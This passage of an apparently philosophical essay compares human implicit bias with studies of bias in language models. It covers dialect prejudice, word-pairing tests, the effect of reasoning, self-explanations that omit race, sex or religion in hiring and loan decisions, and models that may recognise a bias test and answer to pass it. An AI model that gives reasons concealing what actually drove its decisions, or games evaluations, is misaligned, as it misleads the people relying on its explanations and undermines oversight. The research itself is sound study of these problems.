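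How strongly IAT scores correlate with behavior depends heavily on how researchers measure the behavior. Kurdi and colleagues pooled 217 reports with 36,071 participants and found an average correlation of 0.37 in studies with the most suitable methods and 0.02 in those with the least suitable. The better studies, among other things, compared how a person treated two groups instead of looking at one group alone. A later comparison of indirect tests, *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, reports an average correlation of 0.079 for the IAT across 250 outcomes.

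Self-reported attitudes, like the IAT, predict behavior weakly. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* cites one review in which their correlation with behavior was rarely above 0.30, and another in which it averaged 0.38. Still, a particular teacher's IAT score is only weak evidence of whether that teacher grades like Juliet. Lowering the score doesn't necessarily change what a person does, either. Forscher and Lai (2019) pooled experiments on changing implicit measures and found that changes in the measures did not account for changes in behavior.

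### A personal attitude or a feature of the environment?

Psychologists traditionally took an IAT score to reveal an unconscious attitude that the person was unwilling or unable to express. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe an alternative view that has gained ground over the past decade, in which the score mainly reflects the person's surroundings. People automatically keep track of which things occur together, so somebody who has often heard about black people in connection with crime will link the two quickly, whatever she thinks of the connection.

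Some of the evidence comes from simple computer models of word meaning, which represent each word by the words that appear near it in a large body of text. These models show associations much like those that people show on the IAT. The models have no private opinions to conceal, so such associations can arise without hidden opinions.

People can also have biased associations with words that have nothing to do with social groups. They rate "cause" as neutral, but it usually appears near unpleasant words such as "damage" and "illness". David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found that people respond to such words on indirect tests as though they were negative. It is implausible that these people secretly dislike causes, so a neutral rating and a biased association can coexist without a hidden attitude behind the association.

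This weakens the inference from someone's score to her convictions, but the puzzle about Juliet remains. Schwitzgebel describes her by what she does and feels, without mentioning a test. If her surroundings taught her to expect less of black students, she still expects less of them, and they still get lower marks. On a dispositional account of belief, what she believes depends on her dispositions, regardless of where she got them. The environmental view does show that an association alone isn't enough to make someone like Juliet, and that we also need to know whether it affects how that person judges and treats people.

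### Dialect and the judgment of character

Earlier models showed a version of Juliet's pattern. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared what language models associated with African Americans as a group with what they associated with individual speakers of African American English. It tested 12 models from five families: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

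The researchers used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in Standardized American English. In one pair, the first tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the second begins "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they put each tweet into a sentence about what a person who says such a thing "tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with "lazy", "intelligent" or another adjective. Unpaired tweets from each dialect gave similar results.

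When the question named African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, the strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Not every model's stated stereotypes were positive, and GPT-2's list for African Americans included "dirty" and "suspicious". But in all five model families, the adjectives for the dialect were more negative than those for the named group.

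The dialect also affected the models' judgments about what should happen to people. Hofmann and colleagues described trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models favored conviction in 68.7 percent of cases when the defendant used African American English and 62.1 percent when the defendant used the standard dialect. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 and 22.8 percent of cases, respectively. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

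Training with human feedback seems to have widened the gap. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average favorability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For African American English it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. The gap grew from about 0.9 points to 2.1 because the stated stereotypes became more favorable while the covert ones barely changed. The comparison involves only two models, which may also have differed in other ways.

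Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were reacting to informal writing rather than to race. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from standard English adequately explained the results. The experiment is therefore fairly similar to Juliet's case, in that a stereotype affects how the models judge individuals in several areas of life while their general statements remain favorable. But even the newest model tested, a 2023 version of GPT-4, is now long out of date.

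### Pairing words with groups

The test researchers now use most often on chatbots comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first gave GPT-4 standard tests of bias. When a question lacked the information needed for an answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 percent of the time instead of falling back on a stereotype. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

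The next test was a word-association task based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The prompt contains a list of words and two names, such as Julia and Ben, with instructions to write one of the names after each word. Half the words are about careers ("salary", "office") and half are about family ("wedding", "children").

We score an answer by adding the share of career words that went to Ben to the share of family words that went to Julia, then subtracting 1. For example, if there are seven words of each sort and the model gives Ben three career words and Julia five family words, the score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1, a perfectly reversed one scores −1, and an even division scores 0. Apsel and Jones describe the calculation this way, but the formula that Bai and colleagues print divides by the number of words each name received, which would give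 0.16 for the same answer.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 3, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21. In one answer about race, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

Such a complete separation may exaggerate the strength of the association. The model has to choose one of two words every time, so even a slight preference can decide every choice. It also writes the whole list in a single response, so once it has put "black" after "horrible" and "tragic", those pairs are in its context and may make it more likely to continue the pattern. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with people's IAT scores, which are based on reaction times.

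Researchers have since found similar results in other models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked directly. In most categories, however, they tended to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in English and Spanish. Direct and indirect tests can also rank biases differently. In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) tested GPT-4 in five languages and found that age produced the least bias on direct questions but the most on word pairing.

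### Does the model know that the words are about race?

A model might pair "black" with "horrible" because it processes "black" as a color rather than a race. English phrases such as "dark mood" and "black day" link dark colors with bad things without referring to race. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) investigated this by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training.

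They asked the model directly whether it agreed that black was related to negative things, guilt or weapons, and white to their opposites. Post-training cut the rate of biased answers from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. But when they had the model pair the words itself, post-training raised the rate from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. An unbiased model would score 50 percent. At first this looks like the result Hofmann and colleagues reported, except that the covert bias also got worse.

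However, the bias disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake. The post-trained model gave the biased pairing 38.5 percent of the time, so it leaned slightly the other way. When they specified that "black" and "white" meant colors, the rate was 93.6 percent, almost the same as with no explanation, so the model had apparently been treating the ambiguous words as colors.

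Sun and colleagues then studied a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They copied its internal activity at the words "black" and "white" into another prompt, which asked whether a word referred to race or color. Activity from the post-trained version pushed the answer toward color, while activity from the version before post-training carried both meanings about equally. Replacing the activity at those words with activity from a prompt that was plainly about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. This supports their explanation that post-training taught the model to avoid racial bias when it represents the words as being about race, but also made it less likely to represent them that way in an ambiguous list.

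If so, many of these pairings are weak evidence of how the model regards black people. Juliet, by contrast, knows that the student in front of her is black. But the color explanation can't account for the results on dialect, where neither word appeared, or for pairings that involve Julia and Ben. And 71 percent of the pairings were still biased after the intervention, although replacing activity in this way may not fully convey the racial meaning.

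### What happens when a model reasons first

If word pairing depends on quick association, a chain of thought might let the model apply the values it states elsewhere. Apsel and Jones tested this on the 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, with 50 runs for each. The table gives the average scores.

| Models | How reasoning was added | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
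|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | A setting in the same model | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | A different model | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | A setting in the same model | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | An instruction in the prompt | 0.462 | 0.461 |

If a model is equally biased on both halves of the list, a score of 0.589 means that it makes the stereotyped choice for about 79 percent of the words, and a score of 0.181 means about 59 percent. Reasoning therefore removed most, but not all, of Claude's bias on this test. It made no clear difference to Gemini or Llama.

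The GPT figures are harder to interpret. The scores without reasoning came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and those with reasoning from o3, so any difference between the two models, including how OpenAI trained them, could explain the gap. Claude's result is the best evidence that reasoning itself can lower the score, because only the reasoning setting changed. Gemini's result shows that turning on reasoning isn't always enough to lower it.

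Apsel and Jones also gave the models words like "cause" and "provide", which are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside unpleasant and pleasant words respectively. Without reasoning, the models rated the two sets about equally when asked directly, but tended to pair words like "cause" with negative words and words like "provide" with positive ones, the same mismatch that people show. Reasoning did not similarly reduce the bias here. For GPT and Claude the bias was slightly higher with reasoning, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

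Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from training, which concern stereotypes and not the connotations of "cause". If reasoning only interrupted quick associations, it should have reduced both kinds of bias. Their explanation also fits their results for individual stereotypes. Reasoning had the largest effect on pairing race with guilt, which most people would recognize at once as a harmful stereotype. It had almost no effect on skin tone, where the test uses words like "dark" and "light" that have many innocent meanings.

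A less flattering explanation is that a reasoning model may recognize a test of bias and give the unbiased answer, without becoming any fairer elsewhere. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that the reasoning models may just score better on this particular task. As we have seen, lowering people's scores doesn't reliably change their behavior. The models' reasoning might show whether they mention stereotypes before choosing, but Apsel and Jones leave examining it to future work. They also rely on earlier studies for the claim that models of this sort are unbiased when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 are much newer than the models in the dialect study, but both date from 2025, and their developers have since released more capable models.

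### Is a forced pairing conduct?

Suppose an experimenter gave Juliet the list of words on paper and she calmly wrote "black" after all the unpleasant ones. We would hardly call this an implicit bias, since she could see what she was writing and had time to object. The IAT avoids this problem by measuring speed, which people find hard to control. The version for models keeps the words but doesn't measure speed, so in this respect it's closer to a questionnaire with no neutral option.

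Still, a model that writes "horrible – black" when told to pick one of two words hasn't asserted that black people are horrible. A person could complete the same exercise by considering which word most people would choose, or which one sounds more natural. Her answers would show that she knew the stereotype, but she would have to know it to reject it. So the pairing doesn't contradict any of the model's statements about equality.

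A word pairing isn't ordinary conduct either, because it doesn't give anyone a lower mark or cost anyone a job. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of this research, sensibly treats word association, generated text and decision-making as three separate places to look for bias. On the dispositional account, a belief is a cluster of dispositions that includes what comes to a person's mind, so a readiness to link two ideas could still be a small part of a belief. But much of what we hold against Juliet concerns how she evaluates people, so a word pairing matters mainly if it helps us predict evaluations like hers.

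Bai and colleagues tested whether models that reject stereotypes still apply them. They had GPT-4 write short profiles of two people and then decide who should do what. In one case, Julia and Ben were running workshops on weddings and on management, and GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. In another, it profiled a white and a black job candidate and recommended one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. It was more likely to recommend the black candidate for the secretarial position.

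To link the two tests, the researchers had GPT-4 do a word pairing and then make a decision in the same prompt. According to their statistical model, each one-point rise in the pairing score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the pairings were in the model's context when it decided, so after writing "management – Ben", it may have chosen Ben for the management workshop to be consistent. The researchers could avoid this problem by giving the two tasks to separate instances and checking whether the stereotypes with the highest pairing scores also produce the most biased decisions.

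Across the eight models tested, larger ones tended to show more bias in pairing words, but bias in decisions had no apparent relation to size. Eight models are too few to conclude much from this.

The decisions also depended on how Bai and colleagues asked. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, it showed much less bias. It said yes to women studying science 91 percent of the time and to women studying the humanities 100 percent of the time. Similarly, IAT scores predict people's behavior better when researchers compare the treatment of two groups. Either method could resemble real use, since an employer might use a model to rank applicants against one another or to assess each application separately. But few employers would ask a model to divide an executive job and a secretarial job between two people it had made up.

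In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a statistics blog post about an early version of Bai and colleagues' paper, Jessica (2024) argues that none of this should surprise us. Post-training adjusts a model's responses to certain kinds of input, and it would be remarkable if the adjustment carried over to every prompt. She recommends giving more weight to tasks likely to come up in practice, such as ranking résumés. By that standard, word pairing can help researchers find where a model might discriminate, but they then have to check whether the model does.

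### How much of Juliet do the models show?

The table compares Juliet's main dispositions with the results for language models.

| Juliet's disposition | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Says that the races are equal | Post-trained models usually reject stereotypes when asked directly |
| Thinks individual black students less bright | GPT-4 and older models gave lower estimates of IQ for speakers of African American English |
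| Wants more evidence of ability from a black job applicant | GPT-4 favored white candidates for higher-status jobs in paired choices; it was much less biased about one person at a time |
| Feels surprise at a black student's excellent essay | Nobody has shown that a model feels surprise, though older models did treat favorable descriptions of speakers of the dialect as less likely |
| Knows about her bias and tries to correct it | GPT-4 mostly failed to notice bias in its own answers; reasoning lowered the pairing scores of Claude Opus 4.1 |

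GPT-4 comes closest to her, because it states egalitarian views but often shows bias when it judges character, estimates intelligence and assigns jobs. It would be reasonable to call GPT-4 an in-between case of believing* that black and white people deserve equal regard, where belief* is Schwitzgebel's version of belief that sets consciousness aside. For the models of 2025 and 2026, most of the evidence in these studies comes from word pairings and is too weak to support the same conclusion.

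Attention also seems to affect some models' bias differently from Juliet's. Her bias persists while she looks at a black student and sincerely thinks that the races are equal. Making race obvious removed the bias in Llama's word pairings, and reasoning reduced it considerably in Claude's. A model whose bias disappears once it detects that race is involved is less divided than Juliet, and perhaps more like a person who hasn't noticed that her principles apply. But Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly as many stereotyped pairings after reasoning as before.

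A model would match Juliet more closely if it stated the egalitarian view and, with that statement in its context, clearly identified an applicant's race yet rated that applicant below an equally qualified white one. Most of these experiments collected the statements and the biased answers in separate conversations, so they can't show whether a single instance would behave this way.

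## Can models say what drove their choices?

A model that turns down a job applicant will usually give a reason when asked, but that reason may have little to do with what drove the decision. Psychologists reported the same problem in people long before anyone could test AI models for it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a store experiment presented as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

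Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it. Their explanation will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is something odd, such as an item's position on a table. Psychologists call such wrong explanations confabulation, which means sincerely offering a made-up account of one's own conduct.

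Philosophers and psychologists have since questioned how much the experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics about introspection confuse a mental process with its causes. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she chose by how the fabric struck her without knowing that its position made it strike her that way. That seems a fair defense of introspection, but citing the fabric's quality still can't explain why she chose one pair over an identical one.

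Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues studied more ordinary decisions in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two such studies, and 0.57 in a similar study of films. A group of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

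People could in principle reach that accuracy just by drawing conclusions from their own choices. Morris and colleagues therefore paid observers to work out each person's weights from that person's choices. The observers did worse, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the people who made the choices probably knew something that the choices alone didn't reveal.

These results don't really contradict the stocking experiment. The people choosing homes had all nine attributes in front of them, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they decided. Nobody tested whether they would notice an influence that wasn't on the list. So people may know fairly well how they weigh the things they are considering and still miss an influence they would never think to consider.

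### Inferring what mattered from earlier choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) ran a comparable test on language models. In one version, the model has to pick which of two drugs gives patients the better outcome over five years. Each drug is rated low, medium or high in efficacy, safety, durability and adherence, and each is better than the other on at least one of these attributes. The model answers in one line, giving its choice and the attribute that mattered most. Two other versions ask about public policies and software.

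The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 14B, each in two settings, one with more reasoning and one with little or none. For each of the eight combinations of model and setting, and each version of the task, they used answers to 400 problems to estimate how much each attribute influenced the model. They then tried to predict the model's answers to 100 new problems, which they presented in four ways and repeated three times.

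They coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1. For attribute f, let d_f be option A's level minus option B's. The probability p that the model chooses A is then given by

logit(p) = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f.

The weight of attribute f, β_f, is estimated from the earlier choices, and β₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option is labeled A. The product β_f · d_f is what the attribute contributes to this decision. Freedman and Toni define the driver as the attribute that contributes most in favor of the option the formula predicts.

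Here is an example with invented weights, where β₀ is 0.

| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | high | medium | +1 | +1.5 |
| Safety | 1.2 | high | low | +2 | +2.4 |
| Durability | 0.8 | low | high | −2 | −1.6 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | low | high | −2 | −1.0 |

The contributions add up to 1.3, so the model should choose drug A about 79 percent of the time. Safety is the driver because it contributes the most in favor of A. Efficacy has the largest weight, but the two drugs differ enough in safety to make up for its smaller weight. If the model answers "A" and names efficacy as the driver, the researchers count a mismatch.

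The formula predicted the models' choices correctly 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for a rule that gives every attribute the same weight. The models named the driver only 61.0 percent of the time. When the researchers instead had the same model, in a fresh conversation, score how decisive each attribute was, the highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3 percent of the time.

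Results varied widely around the average. GPT-5 nano without much reasoning named what drove its choice in only 37 percent of its software decisions, while GPT-5 mini with more reasoning did so in 85 percent of its policy decisions. More reasoning improved the match between stated and actual drivers for both GPT-5 models and for Qwen in all three versions of the task. The match was worse for Ministral with more reasoning, but the two settings used separately trained versions of the model, so something other than reasoning could be responsible.

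### How far to trust the reconstruction

Freedman and Toni inferred the driver from a formula that assumes fixed weights and adds them up, so a mismatch could mean that the formula is wrong and the model's report is right. They tried two other formulas, and any two of the three agreed on the driver at least 92 percent of the time. The result therefore doesn't depend on one formula, but all three could be wrong together because the researchers fitted them to the same choices.

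The 61 percent figure also makes the models look worse than they are. The formula predicts the wrong option about 20 percent of the time. In those cases, its driver favors the option the model rejected, so a model that names an attribute in favor of its own choice can't match it. If models always name such an attribute, they match the driver in about 76 percent of the cases where the formula predicts the choice correctly. Some of the remaining mismatches occur because the top two attributes are close. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model chose, the mismatch rate was 42 percent in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest and 11 percent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

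The best evidence that the formula identifies real influences on a model's choices comes from deleting information from the problem. In three combinations of model and task, the researchers collected 314 cases in which the model named one attribute and the formula picked another. Deleting the information about the formula's attribute changed the model's choice in 59 percent of these cases, compared with 36 percent for the attribute the model had named. Some of these choices would probably have changed anyway, because across all the settings, two answers to repeated or differently presented versions of the same problem chose the same option only 73 percent of the time. But that applies to both kinds of deletion, so the gap suggests that the formula often identified a more influential attribute than the model did.

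Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a weak, local kind of "superficial belief", a term they base on Schwitzgebel's view that belief consists in surface patterns. The models' choices follow a pattern that the models can only partly describe.

A model might still know its general priorities but misjudge which one decided a particular case, like someone who answered "efficacy" in the example above. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know their general priorities in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each customer had randomly generated weights for five attributes, and the training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. The models couldn't infer the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as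 high ones.

When the researchers then asked for the weights in separate conversations, the weights the models reported had a correlation of 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o mini) with those implied by their choices. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. After further training on accurate reports about half the customers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to what Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth correctly. Either way, the models could accurately report something about their own choices that their training data didn't state.

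### Reasons that leave out race and sex

A model that can report an influence when asked may still not mention it unprompted. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues reported that chains of thought can leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers have since found the same omission in more realistic tasks, including hiring.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or sex, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the models treated the applicants almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by as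 much as 12 percentage points. Any bias favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

The researchers looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. They found 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the applicant's race or sex. The model's reasoning never cited either as a factor in these cases. Some of the 63 changes may have been due to chance, but chance wouldn't produce such a large difference in one direction.

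Karvonen and Marks could also change the internal activity of four openly available models. They compared each model's average activity for texts about Black people and about white people, and treated the difference as a direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint along both directions. The bias fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The method worked even when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group. So an internal representation of race seems to have helped cause these models' decisions.

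*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, looking for influences the models did not mention. A language model read some applications and suggested factors that might matter, so the researchers did not have to choose them in advance. They produced two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and compared the decisions. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

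Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, even though the finances were identical. The model described the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one version, but wrote that good credit outweighed the debt when it approved the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

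Most of the effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 points. Across the three tasks, every unmentioned effect of sex favored women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favored the minority group. The two Gemma models also approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B preferred applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it.

One race-related factor came up in 67.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary answers, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes called an applicant's background irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as mentioning the factor, so their method would exclude a model that calls race irrelevant but is still influenced by it. This is a drawback when comparing models with people, because such a model would resemble Juliet more closely than one that never mentions race.

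### Does the bias always run this way?

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also reports that models favor female and Black candidates, but that they penalize disabled ones. Post-training appears to strengthen both tendencies. The penalty for disabled candidates counts against the explanation that developers have taught models to favor every disadvantaged group. Field experiments have consistently found that human employers discriminate against both Black and disabled applicants, so the models share the bias against disabled applicants but reverse the one against Black applicants.

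By contrast, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender in any model it tested. The setup may explain this, since the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompt became more realistic. A test can also miss a difference of 3 points unless it includes a great many applications. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 for each factor, but they tested only one kind of job, in software engineering, and their models may treat applicants differently for other jobs, such as nursing.

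A model that prefers Black applicants isn't applying the stereotype that affects Juliet's grading. It also differs from GPT-4, which tended to give Black candidates the lower-status job. But it resembles Juliet more broadly, because group membership affects how it judges individuals, even though its instructions forbid this and the reasons it gives don't mention it.

### Bias, confabulation or poor self-knowledge?

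A chain of thought can't list everything that affected a decision, and leaving something out doesn't make the explanation false. But when two résumés differ only in the name, "too little experience" can't explain why the model rejected only one of them, just as quality can't explain a choice between identical stockings.

Such an explanation could arise in at least two ways. Race might affect how the model weighs experience, so that the written reasoning does lead to the decision but is itself biased. Juliet's grading seems to work like this, since she sincerely finds the essay weaker. Or the name might determine the decision independently of the written reasoning, and the model might write whatever reasons fit, which would be closer to confabulation. The two accounts of the same debt in the loan example could have arisen either way.

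An experimenter could separate these possibilities by swapping the reasoning. She would take what the model wrote about the approved application, remove names and other clues to the applicant's identity, put the text in place of the reasoning about the rejected application, and let the model finish. If the model now approved that application, the bias would be working through the reasoning, as in implicit bias. If the model still rejected it, the reasoning would have had little effect on the decision.

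Neither result would show whether the model knows about the influence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model is unlikely to know, because it produces an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its prediction. If so, a model should explain its own behavior no better than another model could. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this and found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behavior in other cases more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. Morris and colleagues obtained the same kind of evidence by comparing people with observers.

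However, an explanation can be useful overall and still omit a particular influence. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people predict a model's answers to altered questions, but that the benefit depended on the alteration. An explanation that cites experience may help people predict how the model will treat a more experienced applicant without helping them predict what it will do if the applicant's name changes.

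Asking the model directly whether race affected its decision isn't a good test either. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Almost none gave the word pairs as a reason. When the researchers suggested the idea, about a third agreed that the words had probably influenced them, but for some answers, the number who said so was far larger than the number the words could have influenced. A model might likewise report a racial bias because the question suggests one, or deny it because its developers have trained it to say it treats everyone equally.

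Researchers could get around this with Plunkett and colleagues' method. They could train several copies of a model on hiring decisions alone, so that some favored women, some men and some neither, and then ask each copy how much an applicant's sex affects its choices. If all the copies gave the same answer, they would be repeating what sounds plausible or what they had learned to say. If each copy correctly described its own preference, the models would have some self-knowledge. If a copy that had correctly reported favoring one sex then left sex out of its reasoning when it screened applicants, ignorance couldn't explain the omission, and the researchers would have to ask whether the copy was concealing its preference.

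## Do models fail to act on what they know, as absent-minded people do?

Ben knows the bridge is closed but fails to use this knowledge when he drives toward it. A language model would fail in the same way if it could state a fact that should determine what it does next, but acted on something more familiar instead. Psychologists have studied two human versions of this failure, which suggest different tests for models.

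### Captured by habit, or neglecting a rule

From the 1970s on, James Reason and Donald Norman collected everyday slips, Reason partly by asking volunteers to keep diaries of theirs. One common kind, which Norman called a capture error, happens when an intended action overlaps with a more practiced one and the practiced one takes over. In one of his examples, someone who had been playing cards counted pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "jack, queen, king". Reason found that slips tend to happen during well-practiced tasks in familiar places, while the person's attention is elsewhere. Ben's drive fits this description, since his new route presumably begins on the same streets as the old one.

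The psychologist John Duncan studied a failure that doesn't depend on an old habit. In his letter-monitoring task, as *Binet's Error* describes it, people watch pairs of letters and digits flash by. They have to report the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and switch sides when a certain cue appears. People often fail to follow these instructions, even though stringent checks ensure that they understand and remember them. Duncan calls this goal neglect.

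In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) measured how often people fail to follow rules they know. They taught 88 adults two tasks, each with five rules about which key to press for which kind of picture, and questioned them until they got every rule right. Each picture stayed on the screen for two seconds. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. People neglected 28 percent of the rules. In 65 percent of those cases, they could still state the rule correctly at the end of the task.

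Some of these people may have remembered the rule but been too slow to apply it, though this is unlikely to explain all of the neglect. In earlier work by Duncan's group, people neglected a rule more often when the instructions contained more rules, even if they knew they wouldn't need the others in that block of trials. *Inattention and task switching performance* describes Duncan's explanation, that the parts of a task compete for a limited capacity and some don't get enough of it.

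Capture and neglect should produce different errors in a language model. A model prone to capture should go wrong when a case closely resembles a familiar one but differs in a detail that matters. A model prone to neglect should break an instruction more often as the number of other instructions grows, even though it can still repeat that instruction. Most of the relevant experiments test for something like capture.

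### Solving the riddle that nobody asked

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to solve, because three days after Friday is Monday. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions ten times each to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

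The models got 84.9 percent of the original riddles right but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. They looked for a trick in about half of their answers to the altered riddles, and this accounted for 90.8 percent of their mistakes on those riddles. Every model did worse on the altered versions, though the drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and among the largest for Claude Opus 4.6. A group of 100 people did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5 percent right compared with 50.5 percent on the originals.

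To check whether memorization was responsible, the researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of capture, since we would expect a stronger habit to cause more slips when the situation changes.

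The contrast with people is less informative than it looks, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle. The remaining people had no memorized answer to give by mistake. People do make this kind of mistake with material they know well. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported that when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. A fairer comparison would use people who had learned the original riddles by heart.

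None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. But writing out some reasoning doesn't always prevent the error. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions, prompting them to reason step by step before answering. The best models were almost perfect on the originals and much worse on the altered versions. More structured prompts helped but didn't eliminate the difference. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the strongest reasoning models now.

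A model can also get an altered puzzle wrong by misreading it, which doesn't resemble absent-mindedness. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues sorted the errors in models' written reasoning, and one of their categories was steps that distort the clues. A model that takes "Monday" for "Friday" has misread the question, whereas Ben read his email correctly. To tell the two apart, we can have the model first state which day the cowboy left and then answer. If it says "Monday" and then explains that Friday is a horse, it had the fact and didn't use it.

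### Working out the best button and pressing another

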